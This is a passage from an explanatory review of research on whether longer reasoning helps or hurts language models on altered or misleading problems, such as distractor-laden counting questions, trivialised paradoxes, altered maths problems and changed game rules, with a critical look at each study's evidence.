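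DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell most steeply. With five mathematical distractors, it got about 70 per cent of the questions right in its shortest answers and 30 per cent in its longest. Its accuracy did not fall like this when the researchers requested longer reasoning, which suggests that R1's long traces were partly a result of difficulty with the questions. The evidence that longer reasoning itself lowers accuracy is stronger for Opus 4, whose accuracy fell both when it reasoned longer unprompted and when longer reasoning was requested.

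In one trace, Opus 4 abandoned a right answer. The prompt gives it a board game and a video game, with a 13 per cent chance that they are imported. A friend adds that the total is very unlikely to exceed 38 and very likely to be even. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4 correctly answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it considered 2 more than once but kept returning to the percentages, then answered 26 because 13 × 2 is even and less than 38. Gema and colleagues observe that models try to use all the information in the prompt. This is sensible for textbook problems, where most of the numbers matter.

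Only some distractors had this effect. Remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or the behaviour of AI models lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points. Longer reasoning also did little harm on an existing set of school mathematics problems containing irrelevant sentences, although the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens on those. The most damaging distractors seem to be those that a model can plausibly work into its solution.

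The study did not include the counting questions without distractors, but a modern model would surely answer those correctly however long it reasoned. If so, longer reasoning widened Opus 4's gap between plain and misleading questions from almost nothing to 10 or 15 points with mathematical distractors. But adding irrelevant material differs from altering a rule, because the original method still gives the right answer.

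### Famous paradoxes with trivial questions

Another version of the counting task more closely resembles an altered familiar problem. The birthday paradox is that in a group of only 23 people, at least two are more likely than not to share a birthday. Gema and colleagues kept this setup, describing a room of people with a 50.7 per cent chance of a shared birthday, but asked how many rooms there were. The answer is 1. As with the famous puzzles that Malek and colleagues made trivial, the familiar wording suggests a calculation that the question doesn't require.

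There were 812 such questions, based on this and other paradoxes, with up to seven distractors each. Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate as their reasoning got longer, both when they were asked to reason longer and when the length varied naturally. They typically began by comparing the problem to a particular paradox, then applied the complicated solution to that paradox. Longer reasoning made these recitation errors more common.

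o3's accuracy depended more on how recognisable the paradox was than on how long the model reasoned. It did poorly when the paradox was easy to recognise and better when extra distractors obscured it. More distractors tended to help the other models too, though less. In the ordinary counting task, they did the opposite. If the models were simply losing track of the question in a long prompt, distractors should have hurt in both cases, so their benefit here is good evidence that recognising the paradox was the problem.

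There were 92 questions without distractors and 180 at each other level, so the mix of paradoxes may differ between levels. As with the reworded puzzles of Malek and colleagues, the improvement doesn't show whether the models recited a solution or tried to repair an odd question.

In the toy model of wrong starts, a fixed share of traces use the familiar method, but the results for Opus 4 and R1 suggest that this share can grow with the budget. A model that must write thousands of tokens about a question with a one-word answer needs more material, so it writes about the paradox. If the share does grow, longer reasoning would lower accuracy on the altered variant as well as fail to correct wrong starts.

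Gema and colleagues didn't test the real paradoxes, so they couldn't measure the gap directly. The real paradoxes are standard textbook material, and strong reasoning models probably solve them at most reasoning budgets. If so, the gap for Opus 4 and R1 widened by about as much as their accuracy on the trivial questions fell.

### Predicting grades and solving logic grids

In the grades task, a model predicted a student's grade on a scale of 0 to 10 from details such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. The 500 students came from a public dataset in which study time was by far the best predictor of grades, with a correlation of 0.73. Gema and colleagues measured the typical size of the model's errors. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress.

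One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and spent 9 on physical activity. His actual grade was 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning and 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens. With 16,384 tokens, it inferred that exhaustion must be ruining his work and predicted 5.

On this task, the familiar assumption that studying raises grades was correct, and longer reasoning led Opus 4 away from it. The same tendency might help on an altered task, where the familiar assumption is wrong. The result therefore shows that reasoning can introduce errors, but it is weak evidence about the gap between familiar and altered tasks. R1's decline on this task is also weak evidence, because the model sometimes returned a student's ID number instead of a grade, and a few enormous errors can dominate an average.

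Adding examples to the prompt largely fixed the problem, much as it had for GPT-4's base-9 sums. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, every model made smaller errors, and longer reasoning no longer worsened the predictions of any model except o3-mini. The models found the students most similar to the one in question and used their grades as a reference.

Gema and colleagues also tested models on data in which students who studied more had higher grades overall but much lower grades within their own group, where the correlation was about −0.96. The typical error was 0.2 to 0.25 when the examples came from the same group as the student, and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from a different group. Neither figure changed noticeably as reasoning grew from about 100 to 20,000 tokens. With examples from the same group, the models could predict grades that contradicted common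 sense, but they may have done this by copying the grade of the most similar student without detecting the reversed relation.

The logic grids produced the sharpest contrast between requesting longer reasoning and letting its length vary naturally. In each of 200 puzzles, five to eight people stand in a row, each with a different hobby, sport, favourite flower and so on, and the solver uses clues to place them. When the researchers requested more reasoning, the Claude models and o3-mini became more accurate. When length varied naturally, longer answers were less accurate for all nine models.

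If length itself lowered accuracy, asking models to reason for longer should have lowered it too. The drop in accuracy when models choose how long to reason is easier to explain if a model that makes an early mistake runs into contradictions and has to keep searching. The traces fit this explanation, since the model applied the clues systematically in the shortest ones, while in the longest it tried one arrangement after another and doubted its earlier deductions, particularly when clues seemed to conflict. Gema and colleagues suggest instead that an explicit budget may discourage aimless exploration. Both explanations could be true, but the results give little reason to expect extra reasoning to damage a solution that was going well.

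### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Longer reasoning did little harm on some existing tasks that ask a model to override a habit. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Gema and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine of its tasks at several reasoning budgets. In most cases accuracy stayed flat or improved with longer reasoning, so longer reasoning evidently causes failures for different reasons than larger model size does.

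Three of the tasks conflict directly with something familiar:

- One redefines a symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and asks a question that depends on the new value. Sonnet 4 improved with longer reasoning, and the two OpenAI models stayed about the same.
- Another asks for a well-known phrase with a different ending. The OpenAI models improved. Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without it, but reasoning for longer didn't lower its accuracy further.
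- The third asks the model to repeat an ungrammatical sentence exactly, without correcting it. All three models improved.

The ordinary versions of these tasks are very easy, and if the models could already handle them, the gaps narrowed wherever accuracy improved. Unlike the paradox questions, which give no sign that the paradox is irrelevant, these instructions explicitly require the model to depart from what is familiar. But an explicit instruction isn't always enough, as the results on programs with swapped operators showed.

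### Inferring hidden rules from games

A model may also have to work out an altered rule from examples. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts of games and asked them to state the hidden rules. The games were based on chess, Texas Hold'em, dice and blackjack, and each combined normal rules with special ones the researchers invented.

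In the chess game, a normal rule might let a piece move any number of squares diagonally. A special rule might let it move any number of squares in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically. Each game had eight kinds of piece, four with normal rules and four with special ones. Choosing four of the six available rules of each type gives 15 × 15 = 225 combinations, and the researchers made one transcript for each. Every piece moved at least three times. GPT-4o judged whether the rule a model stated had the same meaning as the real one.

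Jin and colleagues compared four ordinary models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2) with four reasoning models (o3, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Grok-3-Mini). Most models identified more than 90 per cent of the normal rules. For the special chess rule about moving two squares vertically, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55 and 65 per cent, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25 per cent. If all four of these models scored above 90 per cent on the normal rules, the gap between their normal-rule and special-rule scores was roughly 25 to 45 points for the ordinary models and more than 65 for the reasoning models. The other games showed a similar pattern.

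This is a much wider gap, but it may not be due to reasoning. Three of the four reasoning models were relatively small versions, and no model ran at more than one budget. The special rules are both less familiar and more complicated than the normal ones. Three moves may not be enough to identify a two-part rule, and a model that found a different rule consistent with all three would still get no credit. GPT-4o was both one of the tested models and the judge, so the grading might have favoured rules phrased in its own way.

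To explain how reasoning could make matters worse, Jin and colleagues treat it as a series of corrections to an initial guess. At each step, the model poses a smaller question, answers it and adjusts its belief. If *e*<sub>*k*</sub> is the error after step *k*,

*e*<sub>*k*</sub> = (1 − *γα*)*e*<sub>*k*−1</sub> − *γε*<sub>*k*</sub>.

Here *α* measures how well the smaller question addresses what is still wrong. It is 1 for a perfect question, 0 for a useless one and negative for a misleading one. The weight *γ*, between 0 and 1, is how far the model adjusts its belief, and *ε*<sub>*k*</sub> is random error in the answer, with variance *σ*². If *α* and *γ* stay constant and *b* is the initial squared error, the expected squared error after *N* steps is

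*E*(*N*) = *bρ*<sup>2*N*</sup> + *γ*²*σ*²(1 − *ρ*<sup>2*N*</sup>)/(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* = 1 − *γα*.

The first term shrinks as good questions correct the initial guess, and the second grows as random errors accumulate. Jin and colleagues conclude that the total must fall and then rise, giving a single best length, but the formula doesn't behave this way. If *C* stands for *γ*²*σ*²/(1 − *ρ*²), it can be rewritten as *E*(*N*) = *C* + (*b* − *C*)*ρ*<sup>2*N*</sup>. When *ρ* is between 0 and 1, this moves from *b* towards *C* without ever reversing. With *b* = 1, *γ* = 0.5, *α* = 0.8 and *σ*² = 0.1, for example, the error goes from 1 to 0.39 to 0.16 and levels off at 0.04. In the proof, Jin and colleagues claim that the accumulated noise grows without limit, but it can't exceed *C*.

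The equation predicts that more steps do harm if the smaller questions are misleading. When *α* is −0.2 and *γ* is 0.5, *ρ* is 1.1, and the squared error grows by at least 21 per cent at every step. This resembles a wrong start, with each step taking the model further from the answer. The error could also fall and then rise if later steps are noisier or less well aimed than earlier ones, which seems likely when a researcher forces a model to continue after it has finished. But that is an additional assumption about how reasoning changes with length, which the equation doesn't establish.

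The failed traces suggest that length was a minor problem. Two annotators classified the errors of three reasoning models. Between 40 and 61 per cent, depending on the model and game, came from doing arithmetic on things such as card suits and chess pieces. Most of the rest came from generalising from too few examples or inventing rules that nothing in the transcript supported. Stopping too early or too late accounted for at most 8 per cent. (Arithmetic wasn't always a bad idea, because under one special rule a dice roll wins if its total is a prime number.)

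Jin and colleagues then changed how the models reasoned. They gave the models a template for listing the relevant objects, proposing rules and checking them against the cases. They also added worked examples that avoided unnecessary arithmetic, and limited each answer to 1,000 tokens. Together, these changes raised accuracy on several special rules in the chess and dice games by 20 to 40 per cent, and usually made the reasoning models more accurate than the ordinary ones. Accuracy on the normal rules was already near its ceiling, so the gap between normal and special rules narrowed. The token limit alone brought moderate gains. The template helped more in chess and blackjack, and the examples helped more in dice and poker.

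### An economics exam with irrelevant passages

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026), a much larger experiment, found that reasoning models were more accurate than others but lost about as much accuracy when a problem contained irrelevant information. Akimitsu wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with a single correct answer. A second version of each problem added an economically irrelevant passage, typically of 37 words, that left the answer and the method unchanged. Thirty-eight models answered both versions, with and without a request for a complete explanation, five times each. The problems are unpublished, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

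The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. The table groups the models by whether they reasoned before answering. Accuracy is in per cent, and the last two columns are calculated from the accuracy figures.

| Models | Clean | With red herring | Gap in points | Share of clean score lost | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
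| Reason by default (17) | 66.5 | 55.1 | 11.4 | 17% | 0.48 |
| Can reason, but not by default (16) | 54.9 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 23% | 0.52 |
| No reasoning mode (5) | 44.3 | 30.4 | 13.9 | 31% | 0.60 |

On all three measures, the gap was slightly smaller for models that reason by default, but the differences between the groups in percentage points could easily be due to chance. Models that reason by default may lose anywhere from about 9 points less to about 3 points more than models with no reasoning mode. Akimitsu writes that reasoning ability "confers no protection" but cautions that failing to find a difference doesn't show that the groups are alike. The most accurate model, Qwen3.7 Max, was among the least affected.

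Asking for an explanation gives better evidence about test-time compute, because it compares each model with itself. The request roughly doubled the length of answers from models without a reasoning mode and increased it by about 64 per cent for models whose reasoning mode is off by default. Across all models, accuracy rose from 55.2 to 62.2 per cent on the clean problems and from 43.6 to 49.1 per cent on those with a red herring. The gap grew from 11.6 to 13.1 points, though a change that small could be chance. Some of the extra text may also have explained an answer the model had already reached, which would make this a weaker test of longer reasoning.

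The models seem mostly to have set up the problem wrongly and then reasoned consistently from that mistake. Many of the problems depend on an early judgement, such as whether a budget limit actually restricts a person's choice. When Akimitsu asked for explanations, the irrelevant passage lowered the share of responses with correct reasoning from 57.9 to 45.9 per cent, but the share whose answer followed from the stated reasoning hardly changed, from 85.9 to 84.6 per cent.

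The models didn't seem to detect the added difficulty. Those that reason by default used about as many tokens with the red herring as without it, whereas models in the counting task used more as distractors were added. The models also rated the misleading versions as slightly easier, although that difference is only marginally significant. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the problems the models rated easiest and by 6.1 points on those they rated hardest. Part of that contrast is a floor effect, since models never solved 42 per cent of the hardest-rated problems even without the red herring.

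The irrelevant passage also made answers less consistent from one attempt to the next in models that reason by default, and more consistent in models without a reasoning mode, but only by 1 or 2 points on a 100-point scale. Voting might therefore help reasoning models a little more here, in contrast to Althoubi's finding that reasoning made wrong answers more alike.

The nine models in the counting and paradox experiments all date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may not fail in the same way. The economics exam covers more recent models, but only at their default reasoning settings. In *CaveBench*, higher effort hurt one 2026 model and helped another, so longer reasoning can still lower accuracy, but not in every model.

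## What reasoning traces show and what happens when they are redirected

Token counts measure how much a model writes before it answers, but not how it uses that text. When Opus 4 reasoned for longer about misleading questions, for instance, its traces kept returning to the distractors. If a model uses its extra tokens to reason about the wrong things, redirecting it slightly might narrow the gap between familiar and altered tasks more than giving it more tokens would.

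### The infertile rabbits

Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle starts with one newborn pair. A pair can't breed in its first month, but from then on it produces another pair every month. The number of pairs goes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, with each number the sum of the two before it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changes the puzzle by making the first pair permanently infertile, so the population never grows. An ordinary model answered this version correctly. A reasoning model identified the condition but dismissed its literal meaning as "trivial", concluded that the infertility must be temporary, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

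The trace returned to the choice of rule, as recovering from a wrong start requires, but the model still settled on the familiar one.

The rabbit example comes from ReasoningTrap, a set of 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. For the mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini wrote five variants each of 90 problems from the AIME, an American school competition, and 130 of the hardest problems in MATH500, a standard test. Each variant had to add an unusual condition that changed the solution, not just new numbers. o4-mini and a human annotator then removed faulty variants, leaving 34 AIME and 50 MATH500 problems. The puzzles are trivial versions of ten classics. In one, the solver must say which of 12 coins is heavier after being told that they are all identical.

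Every model answered each problem 16 times. The table gives accuracy on the altered problems in per cent. In the first four rows, only the reasoning mode changes.

| Ordinary → reasoning | AIME, altered | MATH500, altered | Trivial puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 43 → 30 | 47 → 31 | 68 → 37 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off → on | 43 → 21 | 54 → 23 | 65 → 38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off → on | 51 → 47 | 36 → 32 | 73 → 53 |
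| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off → on | 52 → 46 | 50 → 48 | 66 → 66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 46 → 40 | 47 → 38 | 54 → 51 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 46 → 42 | 41 → 35 | 30 → 38 |

Reasoning lowered accuracy in most of these comparisons. The losses for the two Qwen3 models are far too large to be due to chance, but many of the smaller losses could be. The 80 puzzles are also based on only ten underlying ideas, so they provide less independent evidence than 80 unrelated puzzles would.

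The Qwen3 models did worse with reasoning even when they recognised the altered conditions. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the first 15 paragraphs of each answer reflected the altered problem. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B passed this check 84 per cent of the time without reasoning and 96 per cent with it. Among the answers that passed, accuracy fell from 74 per cent without reasoning to 38 per cent with it. The check is lenient, because a passage can pass by resembling any step of the correct solution, but the result matches the rabbit trace.

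Jang and colleagues prefer this second measure, accuracy among answers that pass the check, and conclude that ordinary models follow instructions more faithfully. The measure does not capture how reasoning may help a model notice a condition it would otherwise miss. QwQ-32B passed the check on the puzzles far more often than Qwen2.5-32B (98 against 73 per cent) and gave more correct answers overall, but scored slightly lower on the preferred measure.

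### Budgets, answer keys and hints

The main comparison covers only altered problems, so it doesn't measure the gap between original and altered versions. In a further experiment that does, the researchers ran Qwen3-32B on both versions at several token limits, using budget forcing to make the model answer at each limit. The limits were 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens for AIME, and 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 for MATH500.

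| Limit | AIME, original / altered | Gap | MATH500, original / altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28.7 / 51.5 | −22.8 | 68.0 / 42.0 | 26.0 |
| Medium | 50.0 / 39.7 | 10.3 | 76.5 / 36.0 | 40.5 |
| High | 57.4 / 36.0 | 21.3 | 81.0 / 34.0 | 47.0 |
| None | 72.8 / 29.6 | 43.2 | 85.5 / 30.6 | 54.9 |

Each time the limit was raised, accuracy rose on the original problems and fell on the altered ones. This is the clearest widening of the gap in the budget experiments. If the scores are treated as independent, the 95 per cent intervals for the total widening are about 40 to 92 points on AIME and 8 to 50 points on MATH500. The difference in log-odds also grew, from 1.1 to 2.6 on MATH500.

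Much of the widening of the gap on AIME comes from the original problems, which Qwen3 often couldn't finish within 2,000 tokens. The gap is negative at that limit, which shows that the altered problems need less work. The step model can explain why more tokens help on the long originals, but not why they lower accuracy on the shorter altered problems. A wrong start could explain that decline if a model that continues past a simple answer has more chances to return to the familiar problem.

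Faulty answer keys are another possible explanation. Two of the six altered mathematics problems that the paper prints as samples have wrong answers. One is to solve (*x*² + 2*x* + 1)/(*x*² − 1) = 2. The key lists 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero. Another is to find the smallest positive value of (*abc* − *def*)/(*ghi*), where the letters are the numbers 1 to 9 in some order and *a* to *f* are six consecutive numbers in any order. The key gives 1/36, but (2 × 3 × 5 − 1 × 4 × 6)/(7 × 8 × 9) is 1/84. A third sample problem is to find a least value that doesn't exist.

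If many other answer keys are wrong, a model could lose marks by checking its work, as it would by rejecting −1. Some of the decline at higher limits might then reflect better reasoning. The trivial puzzles are safer evidence because their answers are obvious, but the researchers didn't run them at different limits.

Results for o4-mini are also evidence against a general rule that longer reasoning hurts. Its accuracy on the altered MATH500 problems rose from 26.5 per cent at low effort to 38.5 at high. On the altered AIME problems it went from 19.1 per cent at low effort to 25.0 at medium and 22.8 at high. The paper's main comparison uses the low-effort scores, which understate how well o4-mini can do on the altered problems. Without scores on the original problems, the effect of higher effort on the gap between the original and altered versions is unknown.

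Jang and colleagues sort the failures they found in the traces into three classes, though they don't count how often each occurs:

- **Interpretation overload:** the model keeps proposing new readings of a plain question and may switch between them.
- **Input distrust:** the model assumes a typo or a translation error. One prompt stated that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and the model took that statement for a mistake.
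- **Partial instruction attention:** the model follows only some of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent ones.

They then wrote three hints based on these classes, telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typos and that it must follow the instructions. The best hint raised accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6 to 42.7 per cent and on the altered MATH500 problems from 30.6 to 40.5 per cent, without lowering accuracy on the originals. The gap narrowed by about 10 points in both sets, close to the 11 points o1 gained from a similar guarantee on RoR-Bench. Either narrowing alone could be due to chance, and most of the gap remained.

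### What a trace can hide

Classifying failures this way assumes that the trace shows how the model reached its answer. Jang and colleagues make a similar assumption when they measure "contamination". They convert each paragraph of a trace into a numerical vector that represents its meaning, and do the same for the solutions to the original and altered problems. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs that are closer to the original problem's solution than to the altered problem's. Accuracy hardly changes until the ratio reaches about 40 per cent, then drops sharply. In the reasoning models' wrong answers, the ratio tends to rise as the trace goes on.

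A model that ends up solving the original problem will write text that resembles the original solution, so the ratio describes the failure more than it explains it. The ratio also doesn't show whether a paragraph about Fibonacci numbers adopts the familiar method or rejects it.

Two questions with the same logic show what a trace can leave out. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) gave a small DeepSeek reasoning model the premises that if all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes, and that some aircraft are not planes. They then asked whether some cars are not vehicles. The answer is yes, because the "then" part is false, so the "if" part must be false too. The second question swapped "cars" and "vehicles". Over repeated samples, the model answered no to the first question and yes to the second, which matches the real world.

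Neither of the printed traces appeals to the real world. In the first, the model argues that the premises don't settle the question. In the second, it begins with the same argument, wrongly calling the valid inference a fallacy, then reverses itself in the last line and gives the right answer. Someone who read only one trace would see a mistake in logic, and would have to compare the questions to see the influence of familiar facts.

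A model's answer may not follow from its working. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace in which a small reasoning model adds 66 and 50 in base 7. It gets 6 in the right-hand column and eleven in the left-hand column. It correctly splits the eleven into one seven and 4, so it writes 4 and carries 1. That makes 146, but the model answers 116, the base-10 sum.

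The answer makes this a recitation error, even though the model carried at seven. The model may have recalled the familiar sum instead of using its working, or it may have put the digits together wrongly. So counting recitation errors is an imperfect way to detect wrong starts. Changing one thing and comparing the answers gives better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the trace being an accurate record of the model's reasoning.

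### Judging the facts before the logic

Joishy and colleagues tried such a change on arguments whose conclusions contradict common knowledge. Their test set, CounterLogic, has 1,800 arguments that combine statements such as "All siameses are cats" and "All cats are siameses" under nine rules of logic. They ran 11 models on CounterLogic and five existing tests. The standard prompt already told the models to reason step by step and to ignore whether the premises were true. Even so, accuracy on valid arguments averaged 72 per cent when the conclusion fitted the facts and 58 per cent when it didn't.

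Their method, Flag & Reason (FaR), adds one short question. In most of the tests, the model first says whether the conclusion is factually correct, answering only yes or no. Then, in the same conversation, it receives the whole argument and judges the logic. The paper reports that this narrowed the average gap from 14 points to 7 and raised overall accuracy by 4 points.

The next table shows average accuracy across the six tests, in per cent, with ordinary models separated from the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B.

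| Models | Standard prompt, fits facts / contradicts them | Gap | FaR, fits facts / contradicts them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary models | 71.5 / 56.5 | 15 | 73.7 / 66.0 | 8 |
| Two reasoning models | 74.6 / 66.9 | 8 | 75.8 / 67.1 | 9 |

For the ordinary models, the gap halved because accuracy rose on the conclusions that contradict the facts. One extra yes-or-no answer narrowed the gap more than many of the larger budgets in earlier experiments did. The reasoning models already had a gap of about 8 points and did not improve on average. They may already do something similar, but two models are too few to be sure.

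Almost all of the narrowing came from two of the six tests. On syllogisms, the average gap fell from 27 to 11 points, and GPT-4o's fell from 21 to zero. On LogicBench, a test of formal reasoning, the average gap fell from 18 points to 1. The gap barely changed on the other four tests, including CounterLogic, where it started at only about 4 points.

The syllogism result is more reliable than the LogicBench result. On LogicBench, each model's own judgement of the facts determined which questions counted as contradicting them, and the average gap narrowed partly because some gaps reversed. Llama 3.1 8B went from scoring 5 points better on the familiar questions to scoring 45 points worse on them, which lowers the average gap without making the model less biased.

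The table covers only valid arguments, so models could also score higher by answering yes more often. This seems to have happened on CounterLogic, where accuracy rose by about 5 points on valid arguments but by only 1 point overall, so the models must have done worse on invalid ones. Answering yes more often can't explain the gains on syllogisms, where Llama 3.3 70B went from 81 to 98 per cent on valid and invalid arguments together.

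Joishy and colleagues think that flagging the conflict helps a model set its beliefs aside. But the benefit disappeared when they put both questions into a single prompt, even though the model still had to flag the conflict, so flagging alone is not enough. Asking an unrelated yes-or-no question first would show whether the benefit comes from judging the facts or just from splitting the task into two turns.

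The results are better explained by models starting their reasoning wrong than by their taking too few steps. Both kinds of argument have the same number of steps, and adding links to the chain did not consistently widen the gap on CounterLogic. The added statements were all true, though, so this doesn't test a chain of several false ones. The gap was largest, at more than 30 points, for two rules involving negation. Under one of these rules, *q* follows from "*p* or *q*" and "not *p*".

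To find out which steps drive the reasoning, Joishy and colleagues removed individual sentences from traces and had the model continue from that point. They also generated continuations with the sentence left in place. The importance of sentence *i* for a later sentence *j* is

importance(*i* → *j*) = *m*<sub>keep</sub> − *m*<sub>remove</sub>,

where each *m* is the share of continuations containing a sentence close in meaning to *j*. If *j* turned up in 70 per cent of continuations with *i* and 30 per cent without it, the importance would be 0.4.

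Under the standard prompt, sentences that made plans or recalled facts had the most influence, and expressions of uncertainty also mattered. With FaR, planning remained important, but deduction replaced factual recall among the most influential kinds of sentence. In cases where FaR had corrected an answer, the model also used a larger share of its tokens for deduction. This analysis is stronger than classifying traces by reading them because it changes the trace and observes the effect. However, it measures only the influence of one sentence on another, so it would miss a familiar belief that the model never writes down.

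### The first word of the trace

Nguyen and colleagues redirected reasoning by choosing how the trace begins. They tested small models that DeepSeek had trained on both direct solutions and solutions with frequent checking and reconsideration. Starting the trace with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently led the model to backtrack, while "To" tended to produce a short, direct solution. On standard mathematics tests, the choice of opening changed answer length by a factor of up to 5.8, and openings that led to backtracking generally improved accuracy.

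Without intervention, the models mostly reasoned directly about sums in unusual number bases. Making them backtrack improved accuracy on these sums by "up to 60%". Nguyen and colleagues don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. A score of 20 per cent would rise to 80 per cent in the first case and to 32 per cent in the second.

In the base-7 example, the model that had answered 116 got 146 when its trace began with "Okay". It converted both numbers to base 10, added them, converted the sum back to base 7, and then checked the result by adding directly in base 7. The original trace already carried at seven, so the error looks more like a slip that extra steps corrected than a wrong start.

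On questions about capital cities, the models backtracked by default and would have done better with short answers, because there was nothing to work out and extra steps could help little. When the trace began with "The", the smallest model immediately gave Athens as the capital of Greece. When it began with "Okay", the model gave Athens several times, then questioned that answer and settled on Thessaloniki.

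Because "Okay" both lengthens a trace and changes its direction, the experiment can't show which change made the difference. It also doesn't measure the gap between familiar and altered tasks, because it compares unusual bases with capital cities instead of with base 10. Backtracking might have raised base-10 accuracy too.

Another experiment in the paper suggests why the beginning of a trace matters. Nguyen and colleagues gave small models lists of equations in which one starting value feeds two chains of variables, only one of which leads to the target. Each training solution followed the correct chain without explaining why. As training continued, accuracy on single attempts rose, but pass@*k* for larger *k* eventually fell. The models had become very confident in whichever chain they chose, right or wrong. Reordering the equations could change which chain they chose, even though it didn't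 affect the logic.

This decline disappeared when every training solution first stated which variables the target depended on and then chose the chain accordingly. By the end of training, a model with half a billion parameters solved 93 per cent of problems in one attempt and nearly all within 32. Stating the dependencies in a single sentence before the choice prevented the overconfident wrong starts, but that sentence was added to the training solutions rather than used to redirect a finished model.

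Varying the first word can also restore some of the lost variety in repeated sampling. When Nguyen and colleagues chose the first word at random from the eight most likely, their trained models solved more school mathematics problems within a given number of attempts. On altered tasks, this might produce some samples that don't start with the familiar method, but the researchers tested it only on ordinary problems.

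### Game rules as code

In the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, the rules are blocks of text that the player can push around. "WALL IS STOP" makes walls solid, while "WALL IS YOU" lets the player control them. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, used 45 situations from the game to test whether models follow a rule that conflicts with what a word normally suggests. They measured

Δ*P* = *P*(move that follows the rule) − *P*(move that follows the usual meaning),

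where *P* is the probability that the model assigns to each move. A negative value means that the model favours the familiar meaning.

Llama-3 70B scored −0.18 when the prompt stated the rules in words and +0.29 when it stated them as code. With the rules in words, it favoured the familiar meaning more strongly than the 8-billion-parameter version did, but with code, larger models did better than smaller ones. The models wrote no reasoning in this test, so the change came entirely from how the prompt presented the rules. This suggests that familiar words led the models wrong from the start, rather than that they took too few reasoning steps.

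A model's probabilities can shift without the model solving the puzzle. Xu and colleagues also had models play 45 levels with familiar rules and 45 with altered ones, either by choosing moves directly or by writing a program to solve the level. The table gives the percentage of levels solved. Llama and Qwen received a step-by-step prompt when choosing moves directly.

| Model | Direct, familiar / altered | Gap | Program, familiar / altered | Gap |
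|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 17.8 / 6.7 | 11 | 53.3 / 26.7 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.9 / 20.0 | 9 | 62.2 / 53.3 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.8 / 13.3 | 4 | 40.0 / 31.1 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8 / 13.3 | 44 | 68.9 / 31.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.2 / 13.3 | 49 | 71.1 / 31.1 | 40 |

Writing a program raised every model's score on the altered levels by 18 to 33 points, but it also helped on the familiar ones. Llama's gap between familiar and altered levels more than doubled in percentage points but stayed at about 1.1 in log-odds. Each score is based on 45 levels, so any of the changes in the gap could be due to chance. Writing code made the models much better at the game, but these results don't show that it made them less dependent on familiar rules.

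The game results also don't support the claim that larger models do worse when the rules are in words. With step-by-step prompts, Qwen2.5 72B solved 20.0 per cent of the altered levels, while the 7B version solved 6.7 per cent. Human players who had watched a tutorial solved 95.6 per cent of the familiar levels and 82.2 per cent of the altered ones, so the altered levels may be somewhat harder in themselves.

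DeepSeek-V3.2 solved more than twice as many altered levels when it wrote a program as when it chose moves directly. It used only about 5,700 reasoning tokens when writing a program but reached its limit of 16,000 when choosing moves directly, so more reasoning tokens don't explain the programs' success. The limit may have cut off some of the direct attempts. A program also does part of the work outside the model when it runs, as when GPT-4 used code to look up letter positions in shuffled alphabets.

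Xu and colleagues narrowed the gap by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 600 examples. The model wrote the current rules as a program, and a conventional search program then planned the moves. After standard training, this system solved 88.9 per cent of familiar levels and 60.0 per cent of altered ones. A second version trained on pairs of examples with the same map but contradictory rules, so the model had to use the stated rule to determine which program to write. This version solved 93.3 per cent of familiar levels and 75.6 per cent of altered ones, reducing the gap from 29 points to 18. Both versions used the same search program with the same limit, so the improvement came from writing the right rules before the search.
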